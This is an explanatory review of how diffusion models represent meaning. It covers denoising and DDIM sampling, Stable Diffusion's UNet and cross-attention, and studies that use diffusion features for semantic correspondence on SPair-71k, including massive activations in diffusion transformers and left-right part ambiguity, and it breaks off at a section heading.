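# How Diffusion Models Represent Meaning: Part Correspondence, Low-Rank Noise Directions and Attention Maps

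## How a diffusion model removes noise, and where its internal representations can be read

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time until a clean picture remains. The same technique produces sound and video. A well-known example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI made public in 2022. These models use a neural network, called the denoiser, that is trained to separate noise from the picture. Developers may caption the training images, but they do not outline objects or label their parts. Researchers have nonetheless found a good deal of information about objects, parts, layout and prompt words in the network's internal states. Researchers also study what that information is, where in the network it is located, and whether the network uses it to make an image.

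To study a diffusion model's internal representations, a researcher has to choose both a layer of the network and a moment in the denoising process, and the choice affects what they find. With a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative model, researchers can start with the compact code into which it compresses every image. *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (Fuest, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that diffusion models have no fixed component of this sort.

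### Mixing in noise and predicting it

Each training example begins with a clean image x_0, which for the computer is an array of numbers. The training program picks a noise level t, draws an array of Gaussian noise of the same shape, and mixes the two:

x_t = sqrt(alpha_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 - alpha_t) noise

The result, x_t, is the noisy image, and alpha_t sets the proportions of image and noise. It falls from 1 at t = 0, where x_t is the clean image, to 0 at t = 1, where only noise remains. Many papers describe this forward process as a long chain of tiny additions of noise; the formula gives the result at any point in the chain directly. Fuest and colleagues write alpha with a bar over it, and some papers use alpha for the share of noise instead.

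The denoiser, written eps_theta, receives x_t and t and returns a prediction of the noise. Training adjusts its parameters theta to make the average of this squared error as small as possible, over many images, noise levels and draws of noise:

loss = average of || eps_theta(x_t, t) - noise ||^2

A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the picture. Solving the mixing formula for x_0, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives the predicted clean image:

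predicted x_0 = (x_t - sqrt(1 - alpha_t) eps_theta(x_t, t)) / sqrt(alpha_t)

Suppose alpha_t is 0.25, so that the image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of about 0.87. A pixel of value 0.8 with noise of -0.4 becomes about 0.05. The formula returns 0.8 if the denoiser predicts -0.4, but about 0.63 if it predicts -0.3, so an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise becomes an error of about 0.17 in the pixel. At alpha_t = 0.01, the same error would grow almost tenfold.

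The predicted clean image is an average, because a network that minimises squared error does best by returning the mean of all the clean images compatible with its input. At high noise, many clean images could have produced the same x_t, and their mean is a blur. As t falls, fewer candidates remain and the prediction sharpens. Statisticians call this average a posterior mean, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the function that takes x_t to the predicted clean image the posterior mean predictor in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*.

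The denoising task also gives some reason to expect the network to learn about objects. When noise hides the fine texture, neighbouring pixels help little, so a good prediction has to rely on larger regularities, such as where the eyes usually sit in a face. This argument is only intuitive, but it fits the common practice of looking for meaning at intermediate and high noise levels.

Fuest and colleagues describe networks that predict the clean image instead of the noise, which helps when the input is very noisy, and networks that predict a "velocity", a weighted combination of image and noise. Any of the three predictions can be converted into the others if x_t and t are known, so the predicted clean image is always available.

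### From noise to picture and back again

To generate an image, a program called a sampler starts with pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly. Taking the first predicted clean image as the final answer would not work, since at that point it is a blur of everything the model could draw. The sampler therefore moves in small steps. In DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a widely used sampler, the step from noise level t to a slightly lower level s is

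x_s = sqrt(alpha_s) (predicted x_0) + sqrt(1 - alpha_s) eps_theta(x_t, t)

The sampler computes the predicted clean image, mixes the predicted noise back in at a slightly lower level, and repeats until the noise level reaches zero. Unlike the original diffusion samplers, which add fresh random noise at every step, DDIM in this form adds none, so the same starting noise always produces the same image. A researcher who changes one thing during sampling can therefore attribute any difference in the image to that change.

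Because the procedure is deterministic, it can also be run backwards. DDIM inversion starts from a real photograph and applies the same formula with s larger than t, step by step, until it reaches a noisy image from which the ordinary sampler can regenerate the photograph. The recovery is approximate because each backward step uses the noise prediction made at the cleaner image, while an exact reversal would need the prediction made at the noisier one. Mixing random noise into the photograph is quicker, but denoising from there generally leads to a different picture. Researchers who want to change one feature of a given photograph and keep the rest therefore need inversion.

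Text-to-image models pass the prompt to the denoiser as a further input, c. Most then strengthen its influence through classifier-free guidance. At each step the sampler runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and extrapolates from the second prediction through the first:

guided noise = eps_theta(x_t, t, empty) + eta (eps_theta(x_t, t, c) - eps_theta(x_t, t, empty))

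With eta = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. Larger values amplify the difference the prompt makes. If the prediction for some element is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, and eta is 7.5, the guided value is 0.95. Guidance produces two full sets of internal states at every step, and only the set from the run with the prompt contains information about how the model handles the prompt's words.

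### One image through Stable Diffusion's UNet

Denoising full-size pictures takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, first compress each image with a variational autoencoder, then add and remove noise in the compressed version, called the latent. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists three parts of such a model: a language model that turns the prompt into vectors, the autoencoder, and a UNet that does the denoising. In the versions of Stable Diffusion built for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, so it has 48 times fewer numbers than the picture. In these models x_t means a noisy latent, and the formulas above apply unchanged.

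Suppose the sampler is halfway through generating a picture for the prompt "monkey with hat walking", an example from Tang and colleagues. The 64 by 64 latent enters the UNet's encoder, a series of blocks that extract features and then halve the grid's width and height, to 32 by 32, then 16 by 16, then 8 by 8. The bottleneck is at this lowest resolution, and researchers often call the space of its outputs h-space. The decoder then reverses the sequence back up to 64 by 64, and a last layer outputs the predicted noise as four numbers per position.

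The bottleneck, commonly described as the most compressed state of the image, is compressed only in spatial resolution. Each of its 64 positions corresponds to a square of 64 by 64 pixels in the final picture and holds 1,280 numbers. That makes about 82,000 numbers in all, compared with some 16,000 in the latent that entered the network. The bottleneck lacks fine spatial detail, which the skip connections supply by carrying the encoder's activations directly to the decoder block of the same resolution. Much of the information about an image therefore never passes through the bottleneck, and a researcher who edits only the bottleneck does not change what the skip connections carry.

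The network also takes the noise level, t, as an input. Each block converts t into numbers that scale and shift its features, so the same monkey produces different activations at different values of t. Tang and colleagues used 30 sampling steps per image in their main experiments, so each image has 30 successive versions of every internal state.

Most of the blocks also contain attention layers, which let a position draw on information from elsewhere. In self-attention, the positions of the image grid draw on one another. In cross-attention, they draw on the tokens of the prompt, which are words or pieces of words. Both use the same formula:

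output = softmax(Q K^T / sqrt(d)) V

In cross-attention, each image position has a query vector, which is a row of Q. Each token has a key vector, a row of K, and a value vector, a row of V. The product Q K^T contains a score for each pair of position and token. Dividing the scores by the square root of d, the number of entries in each query or key vector, keeps them in a workable range. The softmax then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output at that position is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

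At the 16 by 16 level there are 256 positions, and the text encoder always outputs 77 tokens (it pads short prompts), so each cross-attention computation produces a 256 by 77 table of weights. The column for "hat", arranged as a 16 by 16 grid, is that word's cross-attention map. In self-attention the table is 256 by 256, and each row is a map of how much one position draws on all the others. Attention layers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, so each word has many maps across heads, layers and sampling steps. Tang and colleagues enlarge these maps to the size of the picture and add them up to get one map per word.

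Attention weights are easy to overinterpret. Each position's weights must add up to 1, even when no word in the prompt has much to do with that position. A large weight shows only that a token's value vector went into the average in a large proportion, not what the vector contained or what later layers did with it.

### Reading a state and changing it

*Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review from Cardiff University, screened 1,489 records from a March 2025 search and included 81 studies, 35 of them on latent spaces. The review warns that researchers use "latent space" for different things, including the noisy image itself, the compressed latent and the activations inside the UNet. It uses "H-space" for the activations in all of the UNet's layers, whereas the editing work that introduced the term used it only for those in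 the bottleneck.

The studies can be grouped by what they examine. Some examine the activations, the numbers that a block of the network passes on. Others examine only the network's input and output, and study how the predicted clean image changes when the noisy image changes. The denoiser Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect for small changes. A third group examines the attention weights.

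A study can take a read-out from any of these objects or intervene on it. In the monkey example, Tang and colleagues take a read-out by collecting the weights for "hat" while the model draws the picture and laying the resulting map over it. The map shows where the weights for the word were high, and collecting them doesn't change the picture. An intervention would be to suppress those weights during generation, starting from the same noise. If the monkey then came out bareheaded, that would be evidence that the picture depends on those weights.

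A read-out can succeed on information that the network never uses. This is a known concern with probes, which are small classifiers trained on frozen activations, because a probe may detect a pattern that every later layer ignores. Interventions can test whether the network uses the information, but a large one can push the network into states that never occur in ordinary generation, and an odd image is then weak evidence of how the network normally works. The most persuasive interventions are small, with effects predicted in advance. Chen and colleagues, for instance, invert a photograph to a noise level between 0.5 and 0.7, add a computed vector to the noisy image at that level only, and let the sampler finish undisturbed. They can then check whether the photograph changes in the chosen region and stays the same elsewhere.

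### Why most of the evidence comes from UNets

Image diffusion models became popular in 2020 with a UNet as the denoiser, a design that engineers first developed for segmenting biomedical images. Access to model weights affected which models researchers studied at least as much as the UNet's early adoption did. Tang and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google did not release the weights of their early text-to-image models, which ruled out any study of the internals, while anyone could inspect Stable Diffusion. Accordingly, Stable Diffusion's UNet appears in 35 of the studies in the Cardiff review, other UNets account for most of the rest, and diffusion transformers appear in four.

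Stable Diffusion switched to a transformer with version 3, in March 2024. *Training Text-to-Image Models 3.6× Faster* (Chopra and Chopra, 2026) describes the usual image or video generator of September 2026 as an autoencoder paired with a diffusion transformer. The leading open models fit this description. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) presents an open-weights diffusion transformer, and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a multimodal one, since followed by the open Qwen-Image 2.1. In October 2026 Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open model of 5.6 billion parameters that outperformed both Qwen-Image 2.1 and Krea 2 in the company's internal tests (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, Black Forest Labs, 2026). It also appears to be a transformer, because the release notes for the software library Diffusers mention a loader for its transformer weights (*diffusers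 Updates & Release Notes*, Releasebot, 2026).

A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches, turns each patch into a token, and sends all the tokens through a stack of similar blocks. In the standard design the grid never shrinks, so there is no bottleneck, and findings about h-space have no direct counterpart. Any denoiser maps a noisy image to a predicted clean image, and Chen and colleagues measure this map in both UNets and transformers. Researchers can read activations after every block, but the layout doesn't make any one block the obvious choice. They can also still read attention maps, though in a different form. In Qwen-Image-2.0's design, the prompt and the image form one joint sequence, so a researcher who wants the map for "hat" has to extract it from a larger table that also covers attention from words to the image and between words.

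## Matching the same object part across two images

Semantic correspondence is the task of finding the point in one image that plays the same role as a given point in another. People can easily match a duck's beak to a penguin's. Comparing pixels does not work, because the beaks may differ in colour, shape, size and angle. If a diffusion model's activations carry information about object parts, they should be similar at matching parts such as the beaks, and in 2023 several research groups found that they are.

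People were already using diffusion models to turn a picture of a dog into a cat in the same pose. To put the cat's eyes in the right place, a network probably needs some internal record of where the dog's eyes were, which gave researchers a reason to look for one.

### One noisy pass through the UNet

The simplest method is DIFT, short for diffusion features. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, extracted these features from existing models without further training. They add noise to a real photograph at a chosen level t, run the UNet once, and keep the output of one decoder block instead of the predicted noise. This output is a grid with a vector at each position. They repeat the process with eight different draws of noise and average the eight grids. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a photograph of 768 by 768 pixels, this gives a 48 by 48 grid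 of vectors with 1,280 entries each.

To match a point p_1 in the first photograph, they look up its vector F_1(p_1), interpolating between grid positions. They then pick the point in the second photograph whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it:

p_2 = the p that maximises cos(F_1(p_1), F_2(p))

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. This procedure is not trained on examples of matched points, so it gives more direct evidence than a probe, whose classifier might have learned the matching on its own.

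Noise is added to the images because the UNet was trained only on noisy ones. The exact noise has little effect on accuracy. DDIM inversion, which computes a particular noisy image for each photograph, was about as accurate but took several times longer.

### What the SPair-71k scores measure

The usual benchmark is SPair-71k, a set of 70,958 pairs of photographs in 18 categories, from aeroplanes and cats to potted plants and televisions. Annotators marked the corresponding keypoints in each pair, and 12,234 of the pairs serve for testing. The score is PCK, the percentage of correct keypoints. A match counts as correct if

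distance from the annotated point <= 0.1 × max(h, w)

where h and w are the height and width of the box around the object. On a dog whose box measures 300 by 200 pixels, the match has to land within 30 pixels.

Researchers compute the overall score either across all keypoints or by scoring each image pair and averaging the results, which is called PCK per image. Suppose one pair has ten keypoints, all matched correctly, and another has two, both wrong. The first method gives 10 out of 12, or 83%, and the second gives 50%. Papers do not always make clear which method they use. Scores below are per point unless the text says otherwise.

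Tang, Jia and colleagues compared each diffusion model with a well-known vision model that had learned from essentially the same images. Stable Diffusion scored 59.5, while OpenCLIP, which learns to pair whole images with their captions, scored 41.4. Both learned from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures. The other two models learned from ImageNet, a large photo collection, without its labels. ADM, an older diffusion model that works directly on pixels, scored 52.0. DINO, a vision transformer that learns to give matching outputs for differently altered versions of the same picture, scored 36.7.

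Some details of the set-up favoured the diffusion model, but not by much. The default prompt named the object's category, as in "a photo of a cat". With an empty prompt, Stable Diffusion still scored 57.6, and with one draw of noise instead of eight it scored 57.9. The researchers chose its layer and noise level by trying many combinations on SPair-71k, and they also searched for the best layers of DINO and OpenCLIP. The result does not depend on tuning to one dataset, since Stable Diffusion also beat OpenCLIP by 83.5 to 67.5 on a benchmark of bird photographs with the same settings.

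The information also seems to arise in the UNet. When Tang, Jia and colleagues matched points with the output of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, accuracy was lower by an order of magnitude.

DIFT reads out the UNet's activations, which establishes that they contain information about parts but not that the UNet relies on this information to draw them. The paper also shows an editing application that transfers a sticker placed on one photograph to the matching spot on others, but it computes the transfer outside the diffusion model.

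### Which block and how much noise

Stable Diffusion's decoder has four blocks. Features from the second block at noise level 261 out of 1,000 worked best for semantic matching, though features from a wide range of noise levels outperformed those from OpenCLIP and DINO.

Geometric matching means finding the same physical point in two photographs of one scene, taken from different angles or in different light. For this task, the researchers switched to the third block, which has a finer grid, and added no noise. They tested it on HPatches, a benchmark that uses the matches to estimate how one view maps onto the other. Stable Diffusion's estimate was accurate to within three pixels in 73.9% of cases, compared with 67.2% for OpenCLIP. Stable Diffusion became less accurate as the noise level rose.

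The predicted clean image suggests why. As t increases, it loses fine detail before the structure of the object. Matching two different cats doesn't require the exact pattern of their fur, but matching two photographs of the same wall requires details as small as scratches.

The useful activations for part matching thus come from intermediate decoder blocks. Tang, Jia and colleagues searched only the decoder and did not test the bottleneck, but the bottleneck is probably too coarse, because each of its positions covers 64 by 64 pixels, more than twice the 30 pixels allowed in the dog example. Low resolution is not a problem when the task is only to identify what the picture shows. In *CleanDIFT*, Stracke, Baumann and colleagues (2024) classified ImageNet photographs by comparing averaged UNet activations, and the lowest-resolution map gave the highest accuracy.

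### What the added noise costs

The noise that DIFT adds to a photograph hides part of it. Stracke and colleagues tested whether the noise also affects the features. They ran Stable Diffusion on pure noise and measured how well the resulting activations, multiplied by a single number, approximated those for a photograph mixed with the same noise. Even at noise level 261, the activations from pure noise accounted for a substantial fraction of the variance in the photograph's activations.

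Giving the UNet a clean photograph with t set to 261 worked worse than giving it a noisy one, presumably because the network was never trained on that combination. Using a clean photograph with t = 0 does not recover everything, since a good part of the activations at medium noise levels resembled neither those for pure noise nor those for the clean image at t = 0.

CleanDIFT avoids this problem with a little extra training. It gives clean images to a copy of the UNet and noisy versions of the same images to the frozen original. Small additional networks, which also receive t, convert the copy's activations into an approximation of the original's at that noise level. Training adjusts the copy and these converters to maximize the cosine similarity between the converted activations and the original's. After 400 training steps, about half an hour on one GPU, CleanDIFT discards the converters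 and uses the copy's own activations.

In CleanDIFT's rerun of DIFT, the extra training raised the score from 59.6 to 61.4, with one pass per photograph instead of eight. The training used no matched points, and its only target was the original UNet's activations, so the added accuracy probably reflects information that the original already had at one noise level or another. Still, the copy is a different network, and we can no longer assume that it works as the image generator does. With the tolerance set by the size of the whole image instead of the object's box, CleanDIFT scored 2.8 points higher than DIFT with one draw of noise and 1.8 points higher than DIFT with eight, so averaging over draws made up only about a third of the difference.

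### Searching for a prompt that points at a paw

A second method from 2023 uses cross-attention maps. If a prompt contains the word "paw", the map for that word tends to have high values on the paws. But most points on an object have no name, so Hedlin, Sharma and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Semantic Correspondence Using Stable Diffusion* (2023), search for an artificial prompt whose map is high at the chosen point.

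They begin with a random embedding e, the set of vectors that would normally come from the text encoder. With the photograph at a fixed, fairly low noise level, they compute the cross-attention map M for one token, averaged over heads and over several layers. They want this map to look like a small round bump centred on the chosen point, so they adjust e by gradient descent to minimise

loss(e) = sum over positions u of (M(u; e, first image) - bump(u))^2

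The UNet stays frozen. Running it on the second photograph with the same e then gives each position a weight, and the position with the highest weight is the match.

An embedding fitted to only one photograph can easily capture accidental details. To counter this, the researchers optimise each embedding over random crops and average the maps from several embeddings with different starting points. On PF-Willow, a smaller benchmark, leaving out the crops during optimisation reduced accuracy from 53.0 to 45.5 at a stricter threshold of 0.05.

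On SPair-71k, Hedlin and colleagues scored 45.4, well below DIFT, and their method was much slower. Computing one embedding for a keypoint takes 30 seconds on a consumer GPU, and they used five per keypoint. DIFT takes about a fifth of a second per pass, and one set of features covers every point in the image. The weak categories were bottles, buses, plants, trains and televisions, which tend to be symmetric.

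The experiment is still useful because it shows that information about parts is available in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt acts on the image. The token's key stays the same when the researchers switch photographs, so the method can work only if the image queries at the two paws are alike. Those queries are linear functions of the UNet's activations, so the result partly repeats DIFT's finding. But the cross-attention layers compute these queries whenever the model generates an image.

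### Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 make different mistakes

DIFT beat DINO, which was then two years old, but DINO's successor DINOv2, a larger model trained on far more images, was much harder to beat. Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) compared DINOv2 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *A Tale of Two Features*. They took the outputs of an early, a middle and a later layer of Stable Diffusion's UNet decoder at noise level 100, compressed each one, and joined the results into one vector per position. The early layer distinguished broad parts such as wheels and seats, while the other two added texture.

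Stable Diffusion scored 57.2 on SPair-71k and DINOv2 scored 55.6, but their scores differed widely by category. Stable Diffusion was far better on televisions (53.3 against 24.2) and potted plants (54.8 against 30.7), while DINOv2 was better on people (68.2 against 55.0) and dogs (64.6 against 53.7).

The researchers also matched every pixel of an object, not just the keypoints, and measured how abruptly the matches jump between neighbouring pixels. Lower scores mean smoother matches. The correct matches averaged 3.4, Stable Diffusion averaged 5.9, and DINOv2 averaged 10.2, with more isolated outliers than Stable Diffusion. In one test with a plain silhouette instead of a photograph, DINOv2 could not find valid matches, while Stable Diffusion still could, apparently from the layout alone. But smooth matches can still be wrong, and Stable Diffusion sometimes smoothly matched the front of one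 bus to the back of another.

Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 were both right on 39.7% of the keypoints and both wrong on 29.2%. Stable Diffusion alone was right on 15.3%, and DINOv2 alone on 15.8%. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on only about 20%, so some points are hard for both models. But choosing the better model for each keypoint would give an accuracy of about 71%.

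The researchers close more than half of the gap with a simple combination. They scale both sets of vectors to the same length, join them with equal weight, and match as before, which gives 64.0. This requires running two large models. Fundel, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Distillation of Diffusion Features for Semantic Correspondence*, reduced the computation by training a single smaller network to reproduce the similarities that DINOv2 and a faster version of Stable Diffusion together assign to pairs of points.

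### Does learning to remove noise cause this?

Tang, Jia and colleagues conjecture that matching emerges because a denoiser has to make a prediction at every pixel and so needs informative features there, whereas DINO and OpenCLIP only have to describe each image as a whole. They tried to test this by comparing ADM with DINO, since both models learned from the same ImageNet photographs without labels.

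ADM is a UNet with convolutional layers and DINO is a transformer, and they also differ in size and many details of training. Any of these differences could contribute to the 15-point gap, so the test does not isolate the effect of the training objective. *A Tale of Two Features* considers the same problem for Stable Diffusion and DINOv2. It suggests that DINO's training may make its features insensitive to position and that the UNet's convolutions may preserve spatial detail, but it does not separate the two explanations because of limited computing resources.

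Later results suggest that the denoising objective is at most part of the explanation. On a sample of 20 pairs per category, the small version of DINO scored 31.4 at best and the small version of DINOv2 scored 52.7. That 21-point improvement is larger than ADM's lead over DINO, and it involved no denoising. The results are still consistent with a looser conjecture, that any objective rewarding local information is enough, because DINOv2's training includes a task on individual patches as well as one on whole images.

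Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, kept the ImageNet data and the denoising objective but changed the network. They started with a diffusion transformer that has separate encoder and decoder parts, and removed the encoder's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so carry early features directly to later layers. PCK rose from 33.3 to 37.2 in a large model and from 35.2 to 39.9 in a larger one. They also changed the number of blocks and the initial weights, so the missing connections alone do not explain the gain. Without the new initial weights, the large model's PCK fell to 13.9.

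Ji and colleagues used photographs of only 256 by 256 pixels, so comparing their scores with DIFT's reveals little. However, their own scores range from 13.9 to 39.9 with the same data and objective, so denoising evidently does not guarantee good part matching. None of these studies tested the conjecture directly by training one architecture twice on the same photographs, once to remove noise and once with DINO's objective.

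### Massive activations in diffusion transformers

The DIFT recipe appeared to fail on diffusion transformers. In *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025), Gan, Tu and colleagues took the raw output of a block in FLUX, a transformer from Black Forest Labs, and scored 29.9 on SPair-71k. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 39.8. Both models generate better pictures than the old UNets, so it would be odd if they contained less information about parts.

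The cause was a few very large values in each patch's vector. In FLUX, two entries are more than 100 times larger than the median entry. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, only entry 676 is this large. These massive activations occur in the same entries for every patch and every image. Their values also vary little relative to their size, so they carry almost no information about what a particular patch shows. Entry 676, for example, averages about -44.5 with a spread of 0.5 across patches.

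The giant entry can still ruin a comparison by cosine similarity. Suppose two patches have vectors that share one entry of 40, and the remaining entries of each vector have a combined length of 10. If those remaining entries are identical, the cosine is 1. If they are orthogonal, it is still 1,600 / 1,700, or about 0.94. The differences between a beak and a wing therefore change the cosine only slightly, and small fluctuations in the giant entry can hide them.

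The correction uses a step that the transformer already contains. Before each attention layer, adaptive layer normalisation rescales the patch's vector and then applies a separate scale and shift to every entry:

new z = (1 + gamma) × LayerNorm(z) + beta

The network computes gamma and beta from the noise level and, in most of these models, the prompt. Ordinary normalisation would shrink all the entries together and leave the giant one dominant. Scaling each entry separately can shrink the giant one more than the rest, and Gan and colleagues found that it does. Their method, DiTF, therefore uses the vector after this step instead of before it. This raised FLUX's score from 29.9 to 65.3, and setting the few entries still unusually large to zero raised it to 67.1.

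The noise level matters most. FLUX recovered most of the gain when the researchers computed gamma and beta from the noise level alone, but it did worse than with no correction when they used only the prompt.

FLUX leads DIFT by 9.4 points if one uses DIFT's average over the 18 categories (57.7), as Gan and colleagues do, or by 7.6 if one uses its total over all points (59.5). The comparison doesn't show that the transformer design caused the lead, because FLUX is also a newer model with different training data. The result is more useful as a warning that a low score from a simple read-out is poor evidence that a network lacks information. The information was in FLUX all along, in a form that the next layer could use but cosine similarity could not.

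Adding DINOv2 raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score from 64.6 to 72.2, but FLUX's only from 67.1 to 67.6. Gan and colleagues think that FLUX's features already resemble DINOv2's, perhaps because larger diffusion models trained for longer develop similar features, or because the training data overlap. They did not test either explanation. If they are right, the complementary strengths found in 2023 were specific to those models and not general to diffusion.

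### Following a patch from one noise level to the next

All the methods so far use one noise level. *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (Choi, 2026) takes FLUX's features for each patch at 31 noise levels, from 20 to 620 on the scale of 1,000, and treats each patch's features as a path. The paths of corresponding patches in different photographs look very similar when plotted in a few dimensions.

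Choi trains a sequence model on the paths, using SPair-71k's annotated keypoints, to give corresponding patches similar vectors and other patches different ones. Because the model learns from labels, its score of 80.5, counted per image, should not be compared with those of DIFT or DiTF. It is more useful to compare it with other methods that use the same FLUX features. A single noise level without training scored 61.1, a plain average over noise levels scored 64.1, and a trained weighting of the levels scored 75.1. Most of the improvement over the untrained features therefore comes from the labels, and about five points come from treating the levels as a sequence.

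The labels also help much less with keypoints that were absent from training. On SPair-U, which adds such keypoints, Choi's model scored 58.7, the trained weighting 54.6 and the plain average 54.9. The model's lead over the plain average shrank from 16 points to 4, so much of what it learned from the labels was evidently specific to the annotated keypoints.

Choi also tested whether the order of the noise levels matters by shuffling them before training. With the same shuffle for every image, the score fell from 80.5 to 76.2. With a different shuffle for each image, it fell to 74.1, about as low as the trained weighting. Choi concludes that the order itself carries semantic information. That conclusion seems too strong, because a fixed shuffle removes no information, and a network could in principle undo it. The 4.3-point drop shows that this kind of sequence model learns more easily from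 a path that changes gradually, so it reflects the model as much as diffusion.

It is also unclear how far the benefit extends to UNets. Choi's method reached 62.3 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Zhang and colleagues had already reached 66.3 with the same UNet in 2023 by training one small layer on features from a single noise level. Both methods used keypoint labels, and both scores were counted per image.

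### How the lead over DINO depends on the counting

Whether diffusion features beat DINO's depends partly on the scoring method. The table gives SPair-71k scores for methods that use no keypoint labels. The per-image figures for DINOv2 and FLUX come from Gan and colleagues.

| Features | Per point | Per image |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 36.7 | 33.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 41.4 | 38.4 |
| ADM (DIFT) | 52.0 | 46.3 |
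| DINOv2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (DIFT) | 59.5 | 52.9 |
| FLUX (DiTF) | 67.1 | 64.0 |

Stable Diffusion leads DINOv2 by four points on one metric and trails it by one on the other, so the two are roughly level and their ranking depends on the metric. FLUX leads DINOv2 by at least ten points on both metrics. Its lead is smaller on AP-10K, a benchmark of animal photographs, when the two animals belong to different species of the same family. In that setting, FLUX scores 61.7, DINOv2 57.3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 46.0.

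That lead is over a model from 2023, and neither Gan and colleagues nor Choi tested against DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025. Their results therefore don't show whether diffusion features are still ahead. A fair comparison would have to control for more than the counting method. The diffusion studies use input images of different sizes, tune the noise level for the task, and often use a prompt that names the object, which a DINO model never receives.

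## Why diffusion features confuse left with right and one repeated part with another

Suppose a researcher marks a cat's left front paw in one photograph and uses Stable Diffusion's features to find the same paw on another cat. The first cat faces the left edge of the picture, so its left paw is nearer the camera, while the second faces the right edge, so its left paw is farther away and partly hidden behind the right. The two near paws look more alike, so a method that picks the most similar point can easily choose the second cat's right paw.

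PCK counts this match as a miss, just as it would a match on the sofa behind the cat. An ordinary benchmark score therefore mixes the ability to recognise a kind of part with the ability to tell parts of that kind apart.

### How many keypoints are ambiguous

In *Telling Left from Right*, Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) measured the problem on SPair-71k. They sorted each category's keypoints into groups of similar parts, such as a cat's two ears or its four paws. They call a match "geometry-aware", or ambiguous, if the second photograph also shows another part from the same group, which a matcher could pick by mistake. They left out parts such as eyes and nostrils, which are often so close together that PCK would count either one as correct.

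By this definition, 59.6% of the matches in SPair-71k are ambiguous. With DIFT, Stable Diffusion's per-image score was 52.9 on all keypoints and 42.5 on the ambiguous ones, which implies roughly 68 on the rest. DINOv2's score dropped from 53.9 to 42.0, so the weakness is not specific to diffusion models.

Zhang and colleagues grouped the image pairs by how far the object had turned between photographs. Accuracy varied more across these groups for ambiguous keypoints than for keypoints in general. For televisions and potted plants, whose pose hardly changes in SPair-71k, accuracy was almost the same on ambiguous keypoints as on the full set.

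### Orientation is easier to read than part identity

The same researchers tested whether the features encode which way the whole animal faces. They labelled 100 cat photographs as facing left, right, front or back, and generated template pictures of cats in these poses. For every position on a photographed cat, they found the most similar feature vector in each template and added up the distances. The template with the smallest total gave the predicted pose.

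Stable Diffusion's features distinguished left-facing from right-facing cats 95.7% of the time, compared with 63.8% for DINOv2's. Both distinguished front from back almost perfectly. Stable Diffusion's activations therefore encode which way the cat faces, even though matching with the same kind of activations confuses one paw with another. One likely reason for the difference is that the pose test pools evidence from the whole cat, while DIFT compares one vector at a time.

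Zhang and colleagues used this information to align poses before matching. Their method mirrors the first photograph if doing so brings its features closer to those of the second. Mirroring makes a left paw look like a right one, so the method also swaps the left and right keypoint labels. Pose alignment and a more precise way of locating each match together raised the score of combined Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 features from 59.9 to 65.4 on all keypoints, and from 49.3 to 56.8 on the ambiguous ones.

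The swap relies on labels showing which keypoints are left-right partners, which a matcher would not normally have. *When Position Favors the Wrong Part* (Wang, 2026) tested a similar alignment on DINOv3, which is not a diffusion model. Accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.9% with the labels but fell to 55.6% without them. The gain from pose alignment is therefore weak evidence that the features alone can identify the correct part.

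Supervised refinement improved the scores much more. Zhang and colleagues used annotated keypoints to train a network of 5 million parameters that transforms the frozen features of both models. The training data included mirrored photographs with the left and right labels exchanged, so the network could not succeed by matching appearance alone. The resulting system, GeoAware-SC, scored 82.9 on all keypoints and 77.4 on the ambiguous ones. Pre-training on annotated animal photographs raised these scores to 85.6 and 82.3, leaving a gap of 3.3 points, compared with 10.6 for the unrefined features.

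The small network receives only the frozen features, so they must contain much of the information needed to choose the correct paw. But the experiment does not show how much of that information came from Stable Diffusion and how much from DINOv2.

### Finding a wheel and finding the front left wheel

A newer benchmark, *SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026), scores recognising a part separately from telling its repeated copies apart. It has 4,000 annotated photographs in 100 categories. Each keypoint is labelled with a concept, such as the centre of a wheel, and, if the part repeats, with its position relative to the object, such as front left. The concept test accepts any wheel as a match for a wheel. The object test accepts only the wheel in the same position, and a cross-category test asks for that wheel on a different kind of vehicle.

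Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 60.5 on the concept test, 49.0 on the object test and 42.7 across categories. DINOv2 scored higher on all three (78.9, 60.4 and 54.9), but its score dropped more from the concept test to the object test.

Dünkel and colleagues also ran a test without any search, which uses the features only to choose among the annotated points of one concept. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the highest accuracy of the models in their main comparison, at 76.8%. DINOv3 reached 76.0% and DINOv2 71.9%, while random guessing would give 41.2%. Stable Diffusion is therefore better than DINOv2 at choosing between wheels, even though it is worse at finding one. On furniture, which has many similar legs, it even scored higher than DINOv2 on the object test, 50.9 to 45.5, although DINOv2 scored far higher on concepts.

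These results rule out the simplest explanation, that diffusion features contain nothing that separates one wheel from another.

### A valid match is often among the top five

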